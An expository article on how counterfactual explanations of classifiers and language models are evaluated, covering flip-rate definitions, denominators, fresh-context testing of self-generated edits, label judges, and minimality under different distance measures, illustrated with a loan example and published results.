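# Validity, fidelity and embedding similarity in the evaluation of counterfactual explanations

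## What a counterfactual explanation is and what can be checked about it

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input, meant to show what would have led a model to a different output. For example, a bank might tell a customer who earns £30,000 a year that she would have got a loan if she earned £45,000. This example and the general statement of the idea for machine learning come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The closest earlier work they knew of, by David Martens and Foster Provost, was narrower. It removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling the pages as adult content.

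A model here is a trained function that takes an input, such as a piece of text or a row of figures about a person, and returns an output. If the output is one label from a fixed list (approve or refuse, positive or negative), the model is a classifier and the label is called its prediction, even when it isn't about the future. The decision boundary is the line or surface in the space of possible inputs where the prediction changes from one label to another.

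Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They argued that none of this requires explaining how the model works internally. Even the small neural network they built as a demonstration had 941 weights, and few loan applicants could use a list of them. A counterfactual explanation describes how the decision depends on outside facts, such as income, without describing the model's internal logic. This makes it easy to produce and read, but leaves open how much a person learns about the model from it. Most of the disputes over testing begin with that question.

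European law has since moved towards this kind of answer. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell such a person the extent to which different data would have changed the result, but merely handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

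### A loan model and four edits

Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's income and debt as inputs, both in thousands. It computes a score, income minus half of debt, and approves the application if the score is at least 30. The application form also records marital status, which the model does not use. An unmarried applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 scores 40 − 15 = 25, so the model rejects her application. With her debt, the decision boundary is at an income of 45.

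Four explainers (an explainer is whatever produces the explanation) each propose a changed application:

| Edit | Income | Debt | Marital status | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 30 | single | 25 | refuse |
| A | 45 | 30 | single | 30 | approve |
| B | 45 | 30 | married | 30 | approve |
| C | 100 | 0 | single | 100 | approve |
| D | 44 | 30 | single | 29 | refuse |

D is wrong, because an applicant who raised her income to 44 and reapplied would be refused again. The other three all flip the decision, so checking only the model's output cannot distinguish them. A changes one thing the model uses, by just enough to reach approval. B combines the same raise with getting married, which may mislead the applicant into thinking that marital status matters. C is true but nearly useless. Almost any lending model would approve someone with an income of 100 and no debt,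 so the applicant learns very little about this model's approval threshold.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers with algorithms for producing such explanations, uses a loan applicant called Alice to show why the size of a change matters. An extra $10,000 or $50,000 of income would get her the loan, but the smaller increase is the one she can use. The review also states an assumption behind any such advice, that the lender will still be using the same model when she reapplies.

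### The formula

The standard definition asks for the nearest input that gets a different output:

x* = arg min d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original input, f is the model, x′ is a candidate edit and d is a distance, which measures the size of a change. The formula picks the candidate closest to x among those for which the model's output differs from its output for x. Guidotti's *Counterfactual Explanations and How to Find Them* defines a counterfactual explanation this way. Verma and colleagues write the condition on the output as f(x′) = y′, where y′ is an output chosen in advance. The two conditions are the same for a model that can only approve or refuse, but they can differ when there are more than two labels. For example, if an explainer is meant to turn a sports story into a business story and the model classifies the result as world news, the edit meets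 the first condition but fails the second.

Which counterfactual is nearest then depends on how the distance d is defined. If d is the total number of thousands changed, A is the nearest counterfactual in the loan example, because a thousand of extra income moves the score twice as far as a thousand of debt repaid.

Wachter and colleagues wrote the problem in a form that a computer can solve by gradual improvement. Instead of imposing the condition outright, they add a penalty for missing the target and minimise the sum:

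λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this version, f returns a score, y′ is the target score, and λ sets how much missing the target counts relative to the size of the change. The procedure finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to y′.

The loan model shows why λ has to grow. The applicant is 5 short, and the smallest change that fixes this is to raise income by t, so the sum becomes λ(5 − t)² + t. For any λ above 0.1, its minimum is at t = 5 − 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.5, that gives a raise of 4 and an income of 44, which is edit D. With λ = 5 the income is 44.9, and with λ = 50 it is 44.99. The income gets closer to the boundary as λ grows but stays below it, so an explainer that stops early, or that doesn't rerun the model on its result, can give the applicant an income that is still too low.

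One of the paper's demonstrations used a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. For each of five students, a counterfactual showed what would have produced an average prediction. For one white student, it was an LSAT score of 34 instead of 39. For both black students, the nearest counterfactual changed the exam score and also changed their race to white, which revealed a dependence on race without anyone having to examine the network's internals. Race did not change in the counterfactuals for the three white students, but the paper warns that this is no evidence that race was irrelevant to the decision, because a counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on.

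Adversarial examples also satisfy the formula. An adversarial example is an input changed in a way people find insignificant that nevertheless changes the model's output, such as a photograph that a classifier assigns to a different class after a few imperceptible pixel changes. Wachter and colleagues call this a counterfactual "by a different name", and the two searches are identical under a suitable distance measure. To exclude such cases, they required the changed input to come from a possible world as well as a close one, but conceded that nobody yet knew how to characterise that world reliably for images.

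### Who writes the edit

Broadly, an explainer is a search algorithm, a separate generator, or the explained model itself. The kind matters for testing because a failed edit means something different for each.

Search is the oldest approach, and most of the explainers in Guidotti's survey use it, building their examples by the kind of optimisation just described. Text makes the search harder because no word lies halfway between "liked" and "hated". HotFlip, a 2018 method, handles this by using the model's gradients to estimate which replacement words would change the output most, then trying combinations of them until the label changes. This kind of search uses the explained model throughout, so when it finds no counterfactual, it has probably run out of permitted edits.

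A separate generator is a second model that writes the changed text. Polyjuice is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences and counterfactuals, while FIZLE simply prompts a general-purpose language model. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods on 1,000 texts from each of two datasets. The explained model was BERT, a small language model tuned to classify each dataset. The methods built on large language models wrote the most natural sentences but often failed to change BERT's output. Such failures are unsurprising when a generator runs without using the explained model, because nothing in the process tests which changes would alter that model's output. The failures are therefore weak evidence about the explained model.

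In *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a generator edits a text to obtain a target label, and the explained model classifies the result. The process stops if the model predicts the target label. Otherwise, the generator tries again, for up to a fixed number of rounds, using feedback from the failed attempt. This feedback may be the explained model's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced its prediction, or a written critique of the edit.

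The last option is to ask the model to explain itself. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinician whose language model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. The clinician asks what would have to differ, and the model answers that it would have rated him low risk at 110. This answer is a self-generated counterfactual, and anyone can check it by giving the model the altered patient in a fresh conversation, since the earlier answer could bias the new one if it were still in the context. *MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement in seven languages, with one model writing the edit and then classifying it. When a model generates its own counterfactual, a failed edit is informative in itself because it shows that the model made a false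 claim about its own behaviour.

People can also write counterfactuals. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a project in which writing and verifying each one took four to five minutes and cost about 80 cents. Often the writers edit a review so that its true label changes, usually to make better training data, whereas a counterfactual explanation has to change a particular model's prediction. The two changes coincide only when the model is right about both versions.

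### Comparing two texts with numbers

In the loan example, it is easy to see what an edit left unchanged because each fact has its own column. This is harder with text, which has no columns. McAleese and Keane's example changes "I liked the movie" to "I hated the movie", where the sentiment has to change and the rest (a person, a film, an opinion of it) should stay. Rewriting the sentence as "The soup was cold" would probably also change a sentiment classifier's prediction, but it would keep none of that content.

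The usual check relies on sentence embeddings. A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder model assigns to a text, and developers train encoders so that texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. The encoder in the iFlip experiments, which Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page describes, turns every sentence or paragraph into 384 numbers. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space of 384 dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such arrows:

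cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the lengths of the arrows. For example, if two texts are represented by u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the products add up to 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, each arrow has length √(9 + 16) = 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, arrows at right angles score 0, and opposite arrows score −1. Length doesn't affect the score, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) score exactly 1.

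Both 2026 papers average this number over their edits and report it beside the flip rate, the share of edits that change the explained model's output. They treat it as a measure of minimality, meaning whether an edit is no larger than it needs to be. Mayne and colleagues use 1 minus this number as one of their distances.

A higher flip rate can come with lower similarity. On news stories, with BERT as the explained model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as the generator, FIZLE flipped 41.6% of predictions at an average similarity of 0.707. The iFlip version that combined several kinds of feedback flipped 97.5%, at 0.460. The lower similarity may be unavoidable, if a story cannot move from one news topic to another without losing much of its content, or the generator may have discarded content it could have kept. We cannot tell which from the averages alone.

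Settling it would not show that the edits explain BERT, either. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review that sorts metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, lists fidelity as one of seven separate qualities. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well an explanation reflects the way the model reaches its output. The review separates it from plausibility to people because the two do not necessarily go together. For example, edit B may seem sensible to a loan applicant even if it does not reflect how the model reaches its output.

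We can ask three questions about a counterfactual explanation: whether the output changed, whether the explanation reflects how the model works and, if the input is text, whether the edit kept the rest of the meaning.

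## Validity: testing whether the output changes

A counterfactual explanation is valid if the explained model, run on the changed input, gives the different output. Edit D in the loan example is invalid. Anyone who can run the model can check this without seeing its weights or training data.

To score an explainer over many inputs, researchers compute a flip rate:

flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)]

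f(xᵢ) is the model's output for input i, and f(x′ᵢ) is its output for the edited version. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum counts the flips, and dividing by N turns the count into a share. Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), who introduced FIZLE in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, call this share the label flip score, as do McAleese and Keane. Others call it validity, or even faithfulness, although a flip alone may not show how the model reached its answer.

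The name of a metric matters less than what is counted, because two papers can report the same percentage under the same name and have measured different things.

### What counts as a flip

The condition in the formula accepts any output other than the original one, while the stricter condition requires an output chosen in advance. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) calls the two tests "class change" and "same class". With n possible labels, n − 1 pass the class-change test and only one passes the same-class test. AG News, a news dataset that many of these experiments use, has four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology), so three labels pass the class-change test.

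The FIZLE prompts specify the label that the edit should produce, but the label flip score counts any change of label. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a score of 90.1% on AG News with GPT-4o as the generator and the simpler of the two FIZLE prompts. The share of edits that produced the requested label could be anything up to that figure. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), which deals with images, counts only edits that the classifier assigns to the target class.

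Whether an edit must produce a specific label or just a different one should depend on the question the explanation is meant to answer. If someone asks why a story was labelled "sports" and not "business", the edit needs to change the label to "business". An edit that changes it to "world" can still be informative for someone who only wants to know what the original label depended on.

A flip is also all-or-nothing, whereas most classifiers compute a probability for each label and output the most probable one. Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs "positive" whenever it gives that label a probability above 0.5. One edit lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.52, and another lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49. Only the second edit counts as a flip, although the first lowered the probability far more.

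*A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses a graded measure, the loss between the model's output for the edit and the output the user wanted, where lower is better. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) likewise adds a graded score to its label test for models that give probabilities. With the squared loss from Wachter and colleagues' formula, the rejected loan application has a loss of (25 − 30)² = 25 and edit D has a loss of (29 − 30)² = 1. D is nearly perfect by that measure, and it is fair evidence that the explainer found a feature that affects the model's output, but the applicant would still be refused. Graded scores therefore help developers compare explainers, but people who will act on an explanation need the hard test of whether the decision changes.

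### Which cases go in the denominator

Explainers sometimes return no usable counterfactual. A search may run out of time, or a language model may decline the request or reply in a form the experimenters' software cannot read. The experimenters then have to decide whether to count these cases as failures.

Suppose we give an explainer 100 inputs and ask for a particular new label each time. It returns 80 counterfactuals. Of these, 60 change the model's prediction, and 45 of the 60 produce the label we asked for.

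| What counts as success | Out of 100 inputs | Out of 80 counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Any other label | 60% | 75% |
| The requested label | 45% | 56% |

All four percentages describe the same run, and each matches a definition in the literature. Mayne and colleagues divide by every case in the dataset, and their tasks have two labels, so any flip is the requested one. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) also divides by all the individuals and requires the target outcome, which gives 45% here. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) requires the target class but divides by the number of counterfactuals generated, which gives 56%. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) sets out a definition by Mothilal and colleagues that divides the number of counterfactuals with a different outcome by the number generated, which gives 75%.

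Mothilal and colleagues also count only unique counterfactuals as successes, which matters when an explainer offers several for one input. If it gave our loan applicant edit A ten times, it would score one success out of ten.

When validity is divided by the number of counterfactuals generated, an explainer can raise its score by returning nothing for hard inputs. If ours had returned only 50 counterfactuals and 45 of them had flipped the prediction, its rate would have risen from 75% to 90%, while the number of people with a working explanation fell from 60 to 45. The remedy is to report coverage as well, the share of inputs for which the explainer returns anything. Multiplying coverage by validity among the returned cases gives the rate over all inputs, which in our example is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reviewed 100 systems and found coverage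 results for only 22% of them, under differing definitions.

*Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) shows that a high survival rate can be misleading if it counts only counterfactuals that worked on the original model. The benchmark mainly tests whether counterfactuals still work after someone retrains or replaces the model, but it also reports coverage and initial validity separately. On a wine quality dataset, 72.8% of the counterfactuals from a method called ROAR-LIME worked on the original model, and 93.1% of those survived such changes on average. Overall, 67.8% of all requests produced a counterfactual that worked both before and after the change, a lower share than for a simple nearest-neighbour baseline.

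Researchers also reduce the denominator by restricting which inputs they score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues scored only texts that the classifier being explained had labelled correctly, and their prompt told the generator that the classifier was right. This simplifies the experiment but leaves out the classifier's mistakes, which are often the predictions people most want explained.

Even with a fixed definition, a method's flip rate can vary widely between datasets. In McAleese and Keane's comparison, the simpler FIZLE prompt changed BERT's prediction for 88% of movie-review sentences. With the same generator, the same prompt changed only 42% of predictions on QNLI, a dataset where the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. CLOSS, a search method that uses the classifier's gradients, changed 96% on the movie reviews and 99% on QNLI. The gap between the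 two methods was therefore 8 percentage points on the movie reviews and 57 on QNLI.

### Models whose answers vary

A classifier like BERT always gives the same label for the same text, but a language model may give different ones. It generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on the probabilities of the candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

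A prediction can flip by chance, even when the edit has no effect. Suppose a model rates a patient as high risk in 90% of runs and low risk in the other 10%. If we run the unchanged record twice, the two answers will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. An edit with no effect would therefore seem to flip the prediction in 18% of tests.

The remedy is to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often each answer comes up. If the model answers "high risk" in 18 of 20 runs on the original record and in 4 of 20 on the edited one, the edit made a difference. If the counts are 18 and 17, we have no reason to think it did. Running the unedited inputs twice gives a baseline flip rate for the whole experiment. If 18% of answers flip after an edit and 18% also flip without one, the flips are not evidence that the edits had an effect.

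The smallest successful edits are the most prone to this problem because they land just across the decision boundary, where the model's output is least stable.

Mayne and colleagues checked whether unstable predictions could explain the failures. In one of their tasks, Llama 3.3 70B predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers had another model write 50 versions of the prompt and collected predictions at temperature 1. The predictions varied only in a narrow band around the decision boundary. Of the counterfactuals that had failed in the original test, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions, so instability could explain at most about 9% of the failures.

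They varied the wording as well as the temperature because a model can answer differently when the same question is phrased another way. Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the random draws. A counterfactual that works under only one phrasing is a weak basis for telling a patient or a borrower what to change.

### Why the model needs a fresh context to judge its own edit

With a self-generated counterfactual, the same model makes the prediction, writes the edit and then classifies the edit. If this all happens in one conversation, the model's context (the text it processes when it answers) at the last step includes the original input, the first prediction, the request for an edit that would change that prediction, and the edit itself, which the model offered as a case that would get the new answer. The model can then give the new answer by staying consistent with the conversation, whatever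 the edit contains.

The model made its first prediction, f(x), without the conversation in its context. The test should compare that prediction with f(x′), where x′ is the edited input. If the conversation stays in the context, the test instead compares f(x) with f(conversation + x′). Both the input and the context have then changed, so we can't attribute a difference in output to the edit.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tests validity with three prompts. In the paper's example, the model first classifies the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" as negative. The second prompt states that the paragraph was classified as negative and requests a minimal edit that would make the classifier predict "positive". The model writes that the movie was engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly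 surprising. In the third prompt, the model receives this new sentence with the same instruction as in the first prompt and no mention of an edit.

Only the final classification needs a fresh conversation. In one variant, Kalyvas and colleagues put the first two steps in a single conversation, so the model could see its own prediction while writing the edit. This variant gave the highest flip rate in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. This is a legitimate way to get better edits because the final classification still ran separately.

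In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) measured how much the earlier conversation affects a model's prediction on an input it has edited, using seven language models and six datasets. After the model made a prediction for the original input, the researchers picked a different answer at random and asked the model to edit the input so that its prediction would change to that answer. They then had the model make a prediction for the edited input twice, once in a fresh context and once with the earlier conversation still in view.

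The difference was largest on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems written as short stories. In the main results, between 0% and 13% of the edited problems were valid in a fresh context, depending on the model. With the conversation in view, the range was 17% to 86%. (A further table has one model, Mistral 24B, at 74% fresh and 1% with the conversation, but this is so far out of line with the rest that the two entries look swapped.)

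A made-up problem shows how such a gap can arise. A shop sells 4 boxes of 6 pencils, and the model correctly answers that there are 24 pencils. We ask it to change the problem so that the answer is 30. Changing 4 boxes to 5 would work, but suppose it writes "4 boxes of 8 pencils" instead. In a fresh context, the model solves the new problem and gets 32, so the counterfactual is invalid. In the old conversation, where it has just presented 30 as the answer, it may well repeat "30".

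On GSM8K, a valid edit must produce one exact number, so the model has to work backwards from that number to a problem that yields it. If any change in the answer had counted, most edits would probably have passed, because changing almost any quantity in a maths problem changes the solution. The low validity therefore doesn't mean that the edits had no effect on the models' answers. The gap between the two conditions is stronger evidence, because the models and edits were the same and only the context differed. Testing inside the old conversation would have overstated how well some of these models understood their own behaviour.

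The validity scores in the same tables can be misleading because they leave out inputs for which the model produced no counterfactual. On DiscrimEval, a dataset of hypothetical decisions about people, Gemma 9B produced a counterfactual for 16% of inputs and had a validity of 37%, which would be impossible if inputs without a counterfactual counted as failures. The model therefore produced a valid counterfactual for about 6% of all inputs (0.16 × 0.37).

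Model size makes a large difference in some of these results. In one set, validity was 33% for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 90% for the one with 70 billion. Kalyvas and colleagues later examined this systematically with ten models from two families, on movie reviews and on e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another. The table gives the flip rates for the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over three prompting methods.

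| Dataset | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | Llama 3 (1B and 70B) | 4% | 89% |
| Movie reviews | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 72B) | 12% | 87% |
| e-SNLI | Llama 3 (1B and 70B) | 20% | 89% |
| e-SNLI | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B and 72B) | 51% | 94% |

The rank correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always did better. Each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate, though this can't continue for long once the rate is above 90%. A very small model may fail because it is bad at rewriting text, so we can infer little from a rate of 4% about whether it could have identified the words that mattered. The trend also applies only to whether the output flips. When Mayne and colleagues asked for edits that were also as small as possible, which is harder, they found no clear relation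 between a model's general ability and its success.

All the models in these three studies came out by spring 2025. Newer models probably flip their own predictions more often when allowed to make large edits, but the reason for judging in a fresh context does not depend on how capable the model is.

### The model's label and the correct label

So far, a flip has meant a change in the explained model's output. In data augmentation, where researchers add edited texts to a training set to make a model more accurate or harder to fool, the correct label has to change instead. The iFlip method of Wang and colleagues serves both explanation and augmentation, and papers on the two often use the same terms, "valid" and "label flip", for these different changes.

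For example, a classifier might correctly label the review "I liked the movie" as positive. The table shows four possible edits to the review, with invented predictions.

| | Correct label changes | Correct label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction changes** | "I hated the movie", predicted negative: a valid explanation and a good training example | "I liked the film", predicted negative: a valid explanation that exposes a mistake, but a bad training example if labelled negative |
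| **Prediction stays the same** | "I wanted to like the movie", predicted positive: an invalid explanation, but a valuable training example if labelled negative | "I really liked the movie", predicted positive: an invalid explanation, and no example of the opposite label |

Validity should be tested on the model being explained, because the explanation is a claim about that model. If we want to know what would have changed BERT's prediction, we have to run BERT. A more accurate classifier might correctly label "I liked the film" as positive, but its label would not tell us what BERT does, and BERT's mistakes are part of the behaviour we want explained. This holds for every kind of explainer, so when GPT-4 writes an edit to explain BERT, how GPT-4 classifies the edited text has no bearing on the edit's validity.

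Some researchers require a counterfactual both to change the classifier's output and to be a realistic example of the target class. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, for example, also measures the share of edited images that an "oracle" assigns to the target class. The oracle is a second classifier whose labels are treated as correct. If the explained classifier assigns most of the edited images to the target class but the oracle does not, the explainer has probably been producing adversarial examples.

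The oracle's test is useful as a warning, but making it a condition of validity would discard some of the best explanations. If the lender's model used marital status, changing "single" to "married" might be enough to get a loan approved. A sound judge of credit would see no reason to change the decision, so the edit would fail the test, even though it revealed that the model was wrongly using marital status.

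Using the model's own predictions to test validity can be harmful in data augmentation. If the classifier in the table were used to label its own new training examples, "I wanted to like the movie" would count as a failed flip. The researchers would then either discard an example that could have corrected the classifier, or add it with the label "positive" and train the classifier on its own mistake.

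The formulas also differ slightly. In data augmentation, the flip rate usually compares the judge's label for the edited text with the correct label of the original, which the judge never labels. Suppose a judge would mislabel a positive review as negative. If an edit changes nothing of substance and the judge labels the edited review negative, the edit counts as a flip. On unedited texts, this flip rate would equal the judge's error rate. Restricting the test to inputs that the judge labels correctly, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did with their classifier, removes the discrepancy.

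### Finding a judge for the correct label

People can judge whether the correct label has changed, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a model instead. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested which models suit this task. Five language models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote counterfactuals for three datasets: AG News, SST2 (movie-review sentences) and SNLI (sentence pairs labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither). Each model used two methods, FIZLE and the related FLARE. Fifteen models then judged the counterfactuals.

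The judges were related in different ways to the model that wrote the edits. Some were the same model or came from the same family. Some were distilled models, which shared that model's architecture but had been trained on a stronger model's output. Others were independent models, used either without fine-tuning or after fine-tuning on the dataset in question.

For comparison, 90 native English speakers labelled a sample of 45 counterfactuals for each combination of writer, method and dataset, with at least two people per text. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.55. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

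κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from guessing. With two equally common labels, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.55 would mean that two people chose the same label about 78% of the time. The human standard in this experiment was therefore usable but far from exact.

Independent judges without fine-tuning best matched the human flip rate. Wang and colleagues divided the number of times each type of judge was nearest to the human rate by the number of times it was furthest away. The ratio was 2.17 for independent judges without fine-tuning, 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for independent judges with fine-tuning. The independent fine-tuned judges had the lowest ratio even though they were among the most accurate on the original datasets. One of them, a version of BERT, scored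 95 out of 100 on AG News, where most of the general-purpose models scored around 80. They suggest that training on the dataset biased these judges.

Even the best judge differed from people by 22.78% on average, and the direction of the error depended on the task. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote edits by the FIZLE method, people found that 62% of its movie-review edits had changed the label, while its own judgments gave 86%. On SNLI, the figures were 100% for people and 56% for the model, so no single correction factor could fix both errors.

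Part of the gap may come from the human participants. In one news edit, Llama3-70B was supposed to turn a baseball report into a business story. In its version, the pitcher Randy Johnson struck out "14 deals" and ended a losing streak "in the stock market", but his team still beat the New York Mets. The correct label for this text is unclear. The researchers suspect that inserted keywords swayed their participants, which might explain the perfect score on SNLI. The instructions may also have contributed to the gap. The researchers told participants that the study was about how people simulate a model's behaviour, then asked them for the most appropriate label, which mixes the two questions that the researchers wanted to keep separate.

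The samples were also small. With 45 texts, a human flip rate of 62% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The comparison was between overall rates, which can match even when the individual verdicts differ. If people classify edits 1 to 60 out of 100 as flips, and a judge classifies edits 41 to 100 as flips, both flip rates are 60%, but the verdicts agree on only 20 edits.

For training data, the individual verdicts matter because each edited text enters the training set with its own label. Wang and colleagues found that models trained with labels from the closer judges tended to perform better, including on data unlike the training set, but still concluded that people need to check the labels.

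## Validity and the size of the edit

Edit C in the loan example is valid, but the same advice (an income of 100 and no debt) would be valid for nearly everyone the lender turns down. An explainer could therefore reach a flip rate close to 100% by returning the same ideal application every time, without using any information about the applicant or the lender's threshold. We learn more about the model from a flip if a slightly smaller edit would have failed.

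Minimality is the requirement that an edit be no larger than the change of output requires. To measure it, we compare the edit with the smallest one that would have worked. Mayne and colleagues call the difference the excess distance:

excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here x′ is the edit the explainer offered, and x* is the nearest valid counterfactual. Edit C is |100 − 40| + |0 − 30| = 90 away from the original application, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in income and debt. The nearest valid edit is 5 away, so C has an excess distance of 85. Edit A, which raises income to 45, has an excess of 0.

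Edit D, which raises income to only 44, has an excess of 4 − 5 = −1. This is below the ideal score of 0 only because D fails to flip the decision, so Mayne and colleagues average excess distance over valid edits alone. When researchers average distance over all edits, failed edits can make an explainer look good. *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI* (Domnich, 2025) compared several search methods on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. By one distance measure, a prototype-based method made the smallest changes, averaging 0.01 against 0.03 for Domnich's own method. But it flipped only 18% of predictions, while Domnich's method flipped 100%, and Domnich attributes part of the prototype method's apparent advantage to those failures.

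### How the choice of distance changes the nearest edit

The nearest counterfactual for our applicant is a raise of 5 only because we measured distance by adding up absolute differences. Two other common measures give different answers. Euclidean distance, or straight-line distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Gower's distance divides each difference by the range of that feature and averages the results. For the table below, we assume that incomes among the lender's applicants span a range of 100 and debts a range of 300, and we ignore marital status.

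| Edit | Sum of absolute differences | Euclidean distance | Gower's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 45, debt 30 | **5** | 5 | 0.025 |
| Income 44, debt 28 | 6 | **4.47** | 0.023 |
| Income 40, debt 20 | 10 | 10 | **0.017** |

All three edits bring the score to exactly 30, and each is the nearest by one of the measures. The applicant would be told to earn 5 more, repay 10, or do a little of both, depending on the choice of measure, which has nothing to do with the lender's model. Calling an edit minimal therefore means little without naming the distance measure.

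The same thing happens with real data. Domnich ran two versions of a search algorithm on a diabetes dataset. One minimised a weighted sum of absolute differences, and the other minimised diffusion distance, which is small when a chain of similar real cases connects the original to the edit. Both versions produced a valid counterfactual every time. The first version's edits averaged 0.29 by absolute differences and 0.72 by diffusion distance, while the second's averaged 1.11 and 0.38. Each version's edits were clearly smaller than the other's on the distance it had minimised, so comparing explainers on a single distance may mostly show which one used that distance in its search.

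### Tables where the true minimum is known

Computing excess distance requires x*, but nobody can be sure of finding it for ordinary text because there are far too many possible rewordings to test. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by building small tables that contain every possible case. Their income task combines 80 ages with 24 levels of education, which gives 1,920 people. The house-price task combines floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors into 1,600 houses, and the model has to predict whether each costs more than $1.5 million. The heart-disease task combines age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol into 1,936 patients.

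A language model first gives a prediction for every case in the table, so the researchers know its whole decision boundary. They can then find the nearest case with the opposite prediction by checking every case. They can also check whether any counterfactual the model offers is valid by looking up the prediction it made for that case in a separate context. The predictions need not be correct for this to work.

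The experiment covered seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each model received two separate requests for every case. The first was to revise the data so that the model would have given the other answer. The second was to make the smallest such change, landing just across the model's "internal decision boundary", and it came with instructions for calculating Gower's distance.

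| Task | Average validity, any edit | Average validity, smallest edit | o3's excess distance, any edit | o3's excess distance, smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.02 |

On the income task, average validity fell from 97.14% to 36.30% when the models had to make minimal edits. Without that requirement, o3's counterfactuals were always valid on all three tasks, but its edits were much larger than necessary. Gower's distance between opposite corners of a table is 1, so an excess of 0.50 means overshooting by half the span of the data. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it made the house-price equivalent of edit C in 46% of cases, returning the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four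 floors.

Across all tasks, the models found the exact minimum in 2.89% of cases with the first request and 14.9% with the second. No model exceeded 32% on any task. But on the income task, asking for the smallest edit reduced the larger DeepSeek model's exact matches from 19.7% to 4.2%.

Validity and minimality do not have to conflict, since the nearest valid counterfactual satisfies both. We would expect the trade-off in the table from an explainer that cannot locate the boundary. Suppose an adviser knows only that the income our applicant needs is a whole number from 41 to 60, with every value equally likely. If he always suggests 60, he is always right and overshoots by 9.5 on average. If we then ask him for the lowest income that will work and he suggests 45, he is right only 25% of the time, but his valid suggestions overshoot by an average of just 2. His validity rate and average overshoot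 have both fallen, although he has learned nothing about the lender.

For this reason, the drop in o3's excess distance to 0.02 or less is not good evidence that the second request helped it locate the boundary. If a model makes only tiny edits, those that work will mostly be for cases already close to the boundary, where there is little room to overshoot. The exact-match rate is a better guide because it counts failed edits against the model. Our adviser, for example, would be exactly right 5% of the time with either suggestion. The rise in o3's exact matches from 2.89% to 14.9% may therefore reflect some real knowledge of the boundary, though part of it could come from cases right beside the boundary, where one small step in the right direction is bound to be the minimum.

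### Possible reasons for the failures

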